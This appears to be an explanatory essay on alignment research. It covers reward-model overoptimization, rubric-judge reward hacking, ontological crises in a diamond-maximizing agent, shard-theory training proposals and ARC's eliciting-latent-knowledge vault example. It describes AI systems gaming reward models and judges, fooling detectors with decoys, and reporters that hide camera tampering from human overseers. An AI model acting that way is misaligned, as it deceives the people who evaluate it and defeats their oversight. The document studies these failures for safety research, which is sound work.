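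*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalizes the idea of a proxy that works only on ordinary behaviour. It calls a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the behaviour of some *base policy*, such as the language model before optimization. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A policy can therefore fall from its peak gold score without reward hacking. In the best-of-n table, the gold score has dropped from 0.75 to 0.70 by 60,000 samples. This is a Goodhart effect but not reward hacking in this sense, because the score is still above the base policy's score of zero.

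Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let G be the optimized policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and G′ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations. Then

G ≥ (1/r) · ( G′ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, another measure of how far the policy has moved. For a language model, it is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the answers that the new policy gives. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. If χ² is 6.25, the square-root term in the formula is 1.5, so the true gain is at least 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6. If χ² is 25, that term is 3, and the formula guarantees only that the policy is no more than 1.25 standard deviations worse than before.

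They therefore recommend penalizing χ² instead of KL. A policy that always writes the garbled answer raises its probability from one in a million to 1, which is a KL of only 13.8 nats but a χ² of almost a million.

In their language model experiment, the median gold score over five runs was 16.94 with the best χ² penalty and 16.81 with the best KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 for training without a penalty. Using a penalty therefore mattered much more than which one they used, though scores also varied less between runs with χ². In their other environments, they compared the results with those of a policy trained directly on the true reward. They didn't do this for the language model because, with enough optimization, the policy could hack the gold reward model too.

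### Measurements from 2026

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for an idealized case. Suppose the answers' true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and nobody has any information about the rest, so the developers can do no better than find the best of those 2M. If p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the KL that they allow, their gain is at most

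σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit grows very slowly with the data. If log(1 + 2pM) is the smaller term, developers have to roughly square the number of comparisons to raise the limit by 41%. The formula also suggests allowing an amount of KL that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Developers who allow less give up improvements that their data would support, while those who allow more risk overoptimization.

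To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight-line fit to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A fit to log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment hardly distinguishes the two. Fits to √M and M were much worse. For the larger proxies, √(log M) predicted significantly better than log M.

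Other recent work replaces the trained reward model with a *judge*, a language model that checks each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. In a science version of the experiment, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

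The stronger judge could have its own biases, but Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift its curve up or down without changing the shape. They concede that this argument doesn't cover a judge whose errors change with the policy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, where the bias might favor long or flattering answers. Optimization that increases the bias term can raise the score while quality stays the same or falls.

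Unlike Gao and colleagues' proxies, the cheap judge had not learned from correct labels for this task, yet the same curve appeared. A Goodhart effect therefore does not require a reward model that misgeneralized from correct labels.

Yang and colleagues try to fix this by ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them. In the science version, dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell by 16 points from its peak, so the method only slowed the decline.

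In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's progress was spurious. At regular intervals, they had a panel of three stronger models recheck the criteria that the training judge had newly credited, and recorded the share that all three rejected. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training, while with a strong one it stayed between 15% and 21%.

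They also found a problem that a better judge could not solve. After training with the strong judge, models that graded answers by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that graded without it preferred the original policy. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. Gao and colleagues' design excludes this kind of failure because their gold model is right by definition. leogao describes it as a gap between what people intend and what the labels record, and thinks it plausible that this gap accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective. The gap would remain even if a reward model predicted every label perfectly, so here the developers have to change the rubric.

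## The diamond maximizer when its physics changes

The medical rubrics failed partly because nobody had written down everything that makes an answer good. Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a diamond-making machine avoids this difficulty because the machine's goal seems easy to define. Nobody could build the machine, because it needs unlimited computing power.

The Arbital article *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. The agent's utility for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

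If an agent failed to promote human happiness, its designers could always blame a poor definition of happiness. Diamond is easier to define, which mostly rules out that explanation, and unlimited computing power rules out a slow computer. A simpler version of the problem also isolates the computer from the world, except for its inputs and outputs, and includes no other agents like it. Arbital suggests that the main remaining difficulty is then *ontology identification*, or linking a goal to a world model whose form the designers cannot foresee.

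The definition already depends on discoveries about physics. It allows for carbon atoms with different numbers of neutrons, and it measures time as relativity requires. A designer in 1900 would have known about neither and would have written simply "carbon" and "time".

### From atoms to nuclei to fields

AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximizes its reward channel, considers every computer program that could predict its observations from its actions. Its designers know which outputs of such a program stand for webcam pixels, but they have no general way to find diamonds in the program's inner workings. They could reward AIXI for seeing pictures of diamonds, but it would then put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

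Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* therefore describes an agent with more readable world models. Its designers know about atoms but not what is inside them. Every model the agent considers is a list of atoms with their types and bonds, where carbon is type 6. The utility function counts type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. This works as long as the world appears to consist of such atoms.

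Then the agent runs experiments that reveal the atomic nucleus. If it adopts a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, the function finds no type-6 atoms to count (Soares 2015, *The Value Learning Problem*). The table adds a later change to quantum fields, and a second function that a better-informed designer might have written. Each function is assumed to return 0 when there is nothing to count.

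| Agent's model | Basic objects | Function that counts type-6 atoms | Function that counts six-proton nuclei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Atoms and bonds | The amount of diamond | 0 |
| Nuclear | Protons, neutrons, electrons | 0 | The amount of diamond |
| Quantum | Fields | 0 | 0, unless the model also lists protons |

The function returns zero even though no diamonds have disappeared. Updating it to count protons would only postpone the failure until the AI's model of physics changes again. Arbital points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, so designers today shouldn't assume that they have the final list of what exists.

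A diamond maximizer can miscount diamonds even when its physics stays the same. Suppose the agent saves memory by storing a crystal as "diamond lattice, 10²² atoms" instead of listing every atom. Its beliefs about the crystal are the same, but a function that counts listed atoms now returns 0. According to Arbital, designers will probably meet this kind of problem long before an agent discovers new physics. The technical tutorial *Ontology identification* calls it the problem of an unknown map, as opposed to an unknown territory.

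### Indifference, clinging and translation

The agent's next action depends on how its designers programmed it. If the function returns an error instead of 0, the agent cannot compare its options. It might stop, though other parts of a complicated program could keep running without a goal.

If the function returns 0, the agent can still calculate expected utilities. Let p be the probability it gives to all the models in which carbon atoms are basic objects, and V(a) the amount of diamond it expects from action a if one of those models is true. In every other model the function returns the same constant c, here 0. The expected utility of a is then

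p · V(a) + (1 − p) · c.

The second term is the same for every action, so it never affects the choice. As Soares explains, the agent is indifferent between all outcomes in the model it believes, and its actions depend on the tiny probability it still assigns to basic carbon atoms existing somewhere. An agent that was 99.9999% sure of nuclear physics would still choose as if it were certain that nuclear physics is false. It would have no preferences at all only if p were exactly zero.

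Arbital's main version of the agent, *AIXI-atomic*, reaches the same outcome in a different way. It cannot adopt a nuclear model, because its designers allowed it to consider only universes of classical atoms. The simplest explanation it can find for its experiments is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer.

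Arbital says it isn't obvious what such an agent would do. It might ignore a mountain of graphite that it could turn into diamond, because it believes the mountain is only part of a simulation, and instead try to send messages to whoever runs the computer. In any case, giving a universe zero probability and giving everything in it the same utility lead to identical behaviour.

The designers would have wanted a third response. The agent should conclude that a carbon atom was really a nucleus with six protons all along, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* and says that no formula for it exists yet. It considers several approaches:

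- The agent could search each new model for something that fits a description, such as objects made of six of one part and six of another, with bonds to four similar objects. This resembles the approach of *Model-based Utility Functions*, and it works only if the designers can guess what the new model will look like.
- It could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But the causes of a picture include the light, the stone and the geological pressure that formed the stone, so the designers would need a rule for picking one.
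- It could ask its programmers. But its concept of a programmer may also depend on carbon atoms, in which case it has lost track of whom to ask.

People seem to manage without a full translation. *Ontological crisis in humans* suggests that we keep our old ontology and values, and use formulas from the new physics only where they improve our predictions. So a physicist can care about a friend's pain without knowing which movements of particles constitute it. An agent could do something similar with a *multi-level* model, which represents a plane as wings for some purposes and as atoms for others. Arbital and Soares describe such models as promising, but Arbital reported no known formal theory for reasoning with them.

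### De Blanc's translation, step by step

De Blanc's paper contains a formula for translating goals, though only for small models. The old utility function U gives a number to each state in the old ontology, O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ (phi) that gives each state of the new ontology, O₁, a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The new utility function is U∘φ, which means applying φ first and then U.

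The map should depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. It should also match their states nearly one to one if the two models are nearly the same. To find it, de Blanc also needs a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it is usually not an exact inverse.

For each action x, a table of probabilities Tˣ gives the next state for every current state. Another table, A, gives what the agent observes in each state. The idea is that either model should be able to simulate the other. To predict a move in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, make the move there and translate the result back. With a good pair of maps, the prediction is close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same holds in the other direction. The two models should also agree about observations. De Blanc chooses the maps that minimize

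Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The products apply from right to left, and D is the KL divergence, summed over all states. (The formula printed in the paper has different terms for the observations, but they don't match its explanation, and in the example below the tables would have the wrong sizes to multiply.)

De Blanc's example is a corridor that turns out to have five cells instead of four. The agent can move left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The table shows the best map de Blanc found, the translated goal of standing at the right end, and an invented second goal that gives a point for each step from the left end.

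| New cell | Corresponding old cells | "Stand at the right end" | "A point per step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 1.495 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1. De Blanc also considers whether the agent should stop one cell short because the corridor is longer than it expected, but finds this less plausible.

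The KL divergence rules out a map that swaps the ends. Such a map would predict the right-hand wall where the agent sees the left-hand one, and the divergence is infinite when a model assigns zero probability to something that happens.

The translation is less accurate in the middle. If the agent stands in new cell 3 and moves right, it reaches cell 4. The translated prediction starts from old cell 2 or 3, moves to old cell 3 or 4, and then returns to the new model. It gives cell 4 a probability of only 36%, and cell 5 nearly 50%. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but this overstates the accuracy for the middle cell, which returns to itself with a probability of only 28%.

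This doesn't matter for an agent that wants to be at the end, but it does for the second goal, because the two steps around the middle are now worth only about half a point each. If the designers wanted every step to count equally, the method hasn't produced the goal they intended.

De Blanc hopes the paper will be a starting point for work on the subject. The method is limited to small, finite models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change and that both models divide time into equal steps. The search also reached several local optima, so a single run may produce a poor map.

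Readers raised other doubts in an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One asked why de Blanc had chosen KL divergence, which gives different results depending on which model comes first. De Blanc always puts the table being approximated first, which is reasonable because the method then penalizes a translation for ruling out what actually happens. Another reader thought it was premature to look for algorithms while so many philosophical questions about ontologies remained open.

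### When is a translation certain to exist?

Before searching for a map, it would help to know whether one exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result about this in *Natural Latents*. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. In both models, the hidden variables account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so once the hidden variables are known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.

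Suppose someone has only the old model. Wentworth and Lorell show that its hidden variable is guaranteed to be a function of the new model's hidden variables, whatever those turn out to be, if and only if it can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Anything that can be worked out from either observation alone is information the two share, and the new hidden variables must account for everything they share. Conversely, the new model could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its hidden variable, so an old variable that cannot be worked out from each of them might be lost. The result holds approximately if the conditions hold approximately.

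Their standard example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, we can work out the temperature from the microscopic state of any large chunk, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one chunk from a distant one. This is encouraging for de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent. If its new quantum model makes the same predictions about the chunks, the model must still contain the temperature in some form, even if it doesn't include atoms.

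However, the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it. Diamond may also be a harder case than temperature. Any chip of a large diamond identifies the material, so "this stone is diamond" probably comes close to meeting the conditions. But the utility function counts individual atoms, and few separate parts of the stone show whether a particular atom has four carbon neighbours.

### The diagnosis

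When the agent adopts the nuclear model, its goal no longer has a settled meaning in its world model, so the question about its score has no useful answer. A score of 0 in the table means only that the function found nothing to count. The agent received no training feedback that could have been wrong. It is still competent, since it predicts the world better than before and could make diamonds if it recognized them. Because it had no training to vary or reward to correct, its goal has to be translated into the nuclear model.

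This makes the diamond maximizer a clear case of an ontological crisis. Optimization did not cause the change, so it is not a Goodhart effect, even though the count of type-6 atoms was a good guide to diamond and then stopped being one. An agent that had learned nuclear physics from a textbook, without making any diamonds, would get the same zeros, so milder optimization would not have helped.

Goal misgeneralization doesn't fit either, because programmers wrote the goal by hand instead of training the agent. The case is less clear in Soares's version, where the agent learns to rate outcomes from examples labelled with the correct amount of diamond. Those labels fit "diamond" and "diamond made of indivisible carbon atoms" equally well, so an agent that pursues only the second has arguably misgeneralized. Whether trained diamond-seekers would fail this way is a separate question.

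### Can an agent with a fixed prior have a crisis?

A commenter in an online discussion of ontological crises argued that an agent of this kind can never abandon its ontology. The agent has a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to different possible worlds before it has any evidence, and its designers define its utility function over those same worlds. Evidence changes the probabilities but adds no new worlds. If the agent observes something strange, it either becomes confused or explains the observation in its original terms, and its utility function applies as before. The designers may find that the function no longer fits reality as they intended. But the commenter saw this as part of the wider problem of extending values to new situations, and thought an agent that had handled that problem well so far would very probably keep doing so.

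The commenter is right about AIXI-atomic. That agent never replaces its model, and its goal is always clear to it, so by the strict definition it has no ontological crisis. Its designers have nevertheless failed at ontology identification. An ontological crisis happens to an agent, while ontology identification is a problem for the people who build it, though the two terms are often treated as synonyms.

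The best reply is that a fixed prior doesn't remove the need for a translation. If the prior contains only atomic worlds, the agent can count carbon in all of them, but none of them is the real world. If it is broad enough to contain the real world, as AIXI's is meant to be, the designers can't write a function that finds carbon in every world it contains. Soares (2015) makes this point about any set of possible environments in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. To judge how well an agent does, somebody must be able to find the terms of the goal inside each environment. De Blanc expected designers to translate the goal for a whole family of ontologies before switching the agent on, which would prevent a crisis by solving the problem that causes it.

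There may be an option between these two. Arbital suggests looking for a *transparent* prior, one that can express an explanation for any computable experience, but only in a language whose categories the designers can read. One candidate is a language of causes and effects. If somebody found such a prior, an agent that used it could discover new physics without ever losing its goal, and the commenter's description would fit that agent well. The commenter's argument also doesn't cover agents with limited computing power, which have to change how they represent the world as they learn.

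A reader of Arbital's article also complained that the problem is an artifact of the diamond example. Diamond seems so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a world model, which the reader considered an obvious dead end. An agent that had instead learned from experience what a programmer is could presumably relearn it the same way under new physics. This is a good argument against writing goals by hand, and Arbital's article draws that conclusion too. But the method would still have to identify the right thing in the new model, and the reader granted that getting agents to care about the real world is a genuine problem.

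### New facts and new ontologies

The commenter was also right that a change of ontology resembles other cases of applying a goal to something new. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong puts all of these cases on one spectrum. It runs from questions with obvious answers, such as whether a repainted car is still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it isn't clear what to do.

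Learning a fact is different from replacing an ontology. If a diamond maximizer with an atomic model discovers that an asteroid contains a lot of graphite, it updates the probabilities of possible worlds and may change its plans completely, but its utility function works as it did before. When the agent replaces atoms with protons, neutrons and electrons, the things over which the function was defined no longer appear in its model. One can test for this by running the old function, unaltered, on the new model and checking whether it still counts what it used to count.

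Carbon-13, which has one more neutron than the common carbon-12, is an intermediate case. If the agent's model classifies atoms by their chemical behaviour, carbon-13 is type 6 and the agent has learned a new fact about where to find carbon. If it classifies them by exact mass, carbon-13 needs a new type, and the function does not count it.

*How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* argues that no formula can determine which answer is right. An agent that has met only carbon-12 has no examples to show whether carbon-13 diamonds are good, so both answers fit everything it knows. The answer has to come from elsewhere, such as what the owner wants. Carbon-13 will do for wedding rings, but an owner obsessed with purity might reject it. De Blanc's method would presumably count carbon-13 as carbon, because the two forms behave almost identically in chemistry. This assumes that things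 that behave alike have the same value. The assumption is harmless for diamonds, but Arbital compares the case to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where it would decide a moral question.

Philosophers have found a similar difficulty with beliefs. People can use the standard Bayesian rule to revise their probabilities when they learn that something they had already considered is true. It is less clear what they should do when they acquire a new concept. One proposal is to keep the old ratios, so that somebody who thought a stone twice as likely to be diamond as quartz would still think so after first hearing of isotopes. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality does not generally require this, because old and new commitments become hard to distinguish when new concepts arrive. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends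 the orthodox view that a Bayesian can treat new concepts as refinements of old possibilities, which is similar to the commenter's defence of the fixed prior.

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) proposes revising the set of possibilities first and only then extending the old beliefs to it. Separating the steps is also useful for goals. An agent has to work out how its new states correspond to its old ones, and then decide what the new ones are worth. With carbon-13 the first step is easy, since any chemist could say which old atoms it resembles, but the agent still has to decide what it is worth.

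## Trained diamond-seekers and the diamond in the vault

Programmers wrote the diamond maximizer's goal by hand, as a formula about carbon atoms. Writers on alignment also discuss machines that learn to seek diamonds through training, machines that maximize the score of a diamond detector, and a machine that guards one diamond in a vault. These machines fail for different reasons, although people often treat them as versions of a single example.

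### Training an agent to value diamonds

Engineers could avoid having to define "diamond" by rewarding an agent whenever it finds a diamond. The usual objection is that the agent will learn to seek something else that fits the training cases. If every diamond in training glitters, an agent that seeks glitter earns as much reward as one that seeks diamonds. People who make this objection often cite evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

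In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Alex Turner proposes a training method meant to avoid this. The post tells a story about a future system and reports no experiment. Its aim is also more modest than Arbital's, since Turner wants an AI that makes a great many diamonds, perhaps among other things, and thinks a pure maximizer would be extremely hard to get. (The story counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, because it tests only whether designers can choose what an AI values.)

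Engineers first train a large network to predict many kinds of data, so that it learns many concepts, including diamond. The network then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. The engineers start rewarding it for going near diamonds only after these two stages. Since the network already represents diamonds, a small adjustment should be enough to connect "there is a diamond" with "go there".

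The engineers also penalize the agent for approaching other objects, to rule out rival goals. The table adds details such as colours to Turner's list of objects, and shows what an agent would do under each of four goals.

| Object | Reward for approaching | "Diamonds" | "Gems" | "White shiny things" | "Colourless gems" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Positive | Approach | Approach | Approach | Approach |
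| Blue sapphire | Negative | Avoid | Approach | Avoid | Avoid |
| Five chairs | Negative | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |
| White china cup | Negative | Avoid | Avoid | Approach | Avoid |
| Colourless topaz | Not in training | Avoid | Approach | Approach | Approach |

The sapphire and the cup eliminate two of the rivals, but "colourless gems" fits every training case. Adding a topaz would eliminate that one too, but some narrower rival would remain. Turner therefore suggests examining the network's internal features and choosing objects until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded cases from the penalized ones. The engineers would then have to rule out only the concepts the network has. Turner also suggests putting a written label under the diamond to activate the concept more strongly. This would introduce a new rival, "things labelled diamond", unless the engineers also put that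 label under some of the chairs.

The tasks then get harder, from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving real-world mazes, and each ends near a diamond. Turner calls a learned influence on the agent's decisions a *shard*. Diamonds are present whenever the agent earns a reward, while mazes are present only sometimes, so training should strengthen the diamond shard most. To make the agent want more diamonds, the engineers penalize it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average. Eventually the agent understands its own training. If the diamond shard still governs most of its decisions, it will avoid any change to itself that would lead to fewer diamonds.

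### Soares's reply

Nate Soares disagreed in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He argued that an agent trained only around diamonds never learns to think, and that once its tasks require thinking, the rewards also strengthen goals such as understanding the world. From its training with diamonds, he added, the agent will probably learn to like glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, and being close to diamonds.

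Soares also thinks the outcome depends heavily on how the agent resolves conflicts between these goals when it reflects on them. For example, someone who loudly enjoys mocking a rival group and feels only faintly uneasy about it may still lose the enjoyment after reflection. Soares expects the agent to fill the universe with something other than diamond.

Turner accepts that the agent will have other goals and that the diamond shard may not form properly, but asks why the other goals should replace diamonds instead of existing alongside them. If diamonds weigh heavily when the agent chooses what to become, it will reject a future without them.

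This seems right, but it assumes that the diamond goal is still strong when the agent reflects. One commenter expected goals tied to planning, such as seeking power, to dominate then, because the agent reflects using its planning machinery. Another treated reflection as a situation like any other and asked how strongly the diamond goal would activate during it after training in mazes. That is a question about generalization, and neither side had an experiment that answered it.

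The commenters also disagreed about evolution. One doubted that people would stop having children if they became more intelligent and powerful. Another replied that richer and better-educated people tend to have fewer children and that fertility below replacement level eventually leaves no descendants.

### What a diagnosis of misgeneralization assumes

Suppose an agent trains on the objects in the table and then fills warehouses with colourless topaz. Its training rewards were correct, it is still competent, and the designers' reward would give it nothing for topaz. This is goal misgeneralization, and training with a wider range of objects might fix it.

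The diagnosis assumes that a rival goal fits all the training cases and that training selects it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment *ambiguous* between two objectives if the same policies are best for both in every training situation. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous, the objectives diverge badly outside training, and the training method may produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, then the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective.

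The theorem therefore covers methods that aren't biased toward any of these agents. Turner's proposal depends on training being biased toward concepts that the network already represents strongly. A reader of Turner's post doubted that this would hold for very large networks, where training may strengthen every goal that fits instead of building on the one learned first. The CoinRun agents trained with coins in the last fifth of each level did learn the intended goal, which shows that helpful biases are possible but gives little reason to count on them here.

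One goal on Soares's list, staying beside a single diamond, needs a different diagnosis. Turner's agent earns rewards for going near diamonds, while its designers want it to make them. An agent that stays beside one diamond may have learned what the reward favoured. That is a specification problem, and the designers would have to fix it by rewarding the agent for making diamonds, because adding more sapphires and chairs to the training would not help.

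### Maximizing the score of a diamond detector

Engineers could instead train a network to recognize diamonds and build an agent that chooses the plan it expects the network to score highest. The agent doesn't have to learn a goal, because the engineers have made the score its goal.

Such a detector may be accurate on every stone its designers test and still give high scores to things that aren't diamonds. Image classifiers, for example, can confidently misidentify a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. An agent that considers only a few plans will probably choose one that produces a real diamond, but a long enough search will almost certainly find a rare decoy that scores even higher.

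This is a Goodhart effect, because the score was a reliable indicator of diamonds until the agent searched hard enough. It is the extremal type if the agent builds strange objects that the detector misclassifies as diamonds, and the causal type if the agent holds a photograph of a diamond in front of the detector's camera. The overoptimized language models failed similarly, except that researchers measured their decline.

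Optimists reply that robust classifiers might avoid the problem. Researchers have trained classifiers to resist small, misleading changes to an image. When a picture of a dog is altered until one of these classifiers labels it a cat, the result, for some of them, looks like a cat. By analogy, maximizing a robust detector's score should produce real diamonds. A detector that also estimated its own uncertainty could steer the agent away from doubtful cases.

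Some quirks would probably remain. For example, if the detector recognized only diamond-shaped diamonds, the agent would have no reason to turn whole planets into crystal, though it would still make plenty of diamonds. The reply is plausible for a limited search, but a classifier that resists today's attacks has been tested at only one level of optimization, and a more capable agent would search further.

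Turner would avoid the problem by not making the detector's score the goal. In a footnote, Turner argues that an agent that values diamonds wouldn't look for something that fools its own concept of them, just as a person who wants to spend time with friends wouldn't look for the experience that would most convince them they were with friends. The person would expect that search to end in daydreaming alone. But the detector agent ranks plans only by their score, so it has no reason to prefer a diamond to a decoy that scores equally well.

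Turner's argument gives a reason to expect that the agent won't deliberately deceive itself, but its concept of a diamond could still contain errors. Turner expects agents to exploit such errors by accident, though not often. The reader who doubted Turner's account of large networks also pointed out that the proposed rewards have errors of their own, so asking what policy would exploit them is still useful.

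### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI that protects a diamond from theft by controlling the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. A *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The AI carries out the actions whose predicted footage gets the best rating.

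So far this is the detector problem, with human judgement as the detector. Actions that replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a false picture, look as good as a successful defence. But here part of the system apparently has the missing information, because the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account to predict the false picture correctly.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer.

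The analysis in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that both the predictor and the human reason with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* searches the predictor's points for the diamond and converts its position into one of the values in the human's net. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

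| Situation | In training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| A robber takes it in full view | Yes | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A robber takes it after tampering clumsily with the camera | Yes | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A robber takes it after tampering undetectably | No | "Gone" | "Still there" |

The two reporters give the same answers in training, so they get the same scores. If training produces the human simulator, asking it questions doesn't protect against tampering that people can't detect.

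### Misgeneralization and mismatched ontologies

If the training answers are correct, the human simulator is a case of misgeneralization, because it competently answers a different question from the intended one and nothing in training distinguished the two.

However, the diagnosis also depends on what counts as the design objective. If the objective is to give the answer a person would give, the human simulator scores perfectly even after undetectable tampering. Christiano and colleagues accept that the simulator is, in a sense, the correct way to produce human labels. In that case, the designers chose the wrong objective.

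Mistakes in the training answers strengthen the case for a specification problem. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, every fully capable agent will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method with no preference among capable agents may still produce an imitator. Random mistakes may do less harm, because the agent can't learn to predict them.

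The vault also involves mismatched ontologies. *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If the predictor had a single variable for whether the diamond was in the vault, the reporter would only have to read it. The two models exist side by side and no agent replaces its world model, so strictly speaking this isn't an ontological crisis. Christiano and colleagues call the problem ontology identification and consider the difference from ontological crises mostly a matter of framing.

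The misgeneralization can occur without the mismatch. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables, and training can still produce an imitator. But a mismatch can affect which reporter training finds. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The direct translator gets more complicated with each layer (such as molecules, atoms and fields) between the two models. If the gap is wide enough, a preference for simple networks favours the human simulator.

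### More data or a better translation?

If the problem is misgeneralization, the natural fix is to add training data on which the two reporters give different answers. One person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

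But training could also produce a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough person, who checks all 100. That reporter would pass this test and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could help by teaching people more, though teaching them everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor. People could instead adopt whatever world model predicts best. But that model might have no variable for diamonds, in which case people could not use it to label where the diamond is, and the attempt to fix the data would run into the ontology problem.

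If the mismatch is the problem, the fix is to find the right translation, for instance by rewarding the reporter for how it computes its answers as well as for the answers. Christiano and colleagues consider favouring reporters that are simple, fast, or reliant on early stages of the predictor's computation instead of the finished footage. The last idea can fail if a robber disables the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. A reporter could then establish that nobody will notice a theft and answer "still there" before the predictor has computed whether the theft happens.

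Christiano and colleagues also propose checking whether answers to different questions are consistent. Suppose a harmless-looking action has a 49% chance of tampering, though people think the chance is 1%, and the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. The human simulator treats tampering and a successful defence as equally good explanations, so it reports each in about 25% of all cases and almost never reports both. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, and these reports are uncorrelated. The strong negative correlation between the human simulator's answers could therefore expose it. A more complex reporter might adjust its answers to hide the correlation, but the researchers say their case against such checks is far from conclusive.

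A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* explains that labels alone are not enough because two settings can have the same easy labelled cases but different correct answers to a hard question. A reporter that must never wrongly say the diamond is safe would have to answer "no" in both, which is cautious but sometimes wrong. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result likewise covers training that depends only on the agent's behaviour, and they suggest using interpretability tools to give feedback. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC sets the narrower task of distinguishing predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which someone tampers with the cameras. This could catch the dangerous cases without translating everything the predictor represents.

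### When the physics changes

The trained agent and the detector agent can both discover nuclear physics, as the original diamond maximizer did. We can tell whether the discovery adds a second failure or only exposes the existing one by asking whether an agent with a perfect goal or a perfect detector would also have failed.

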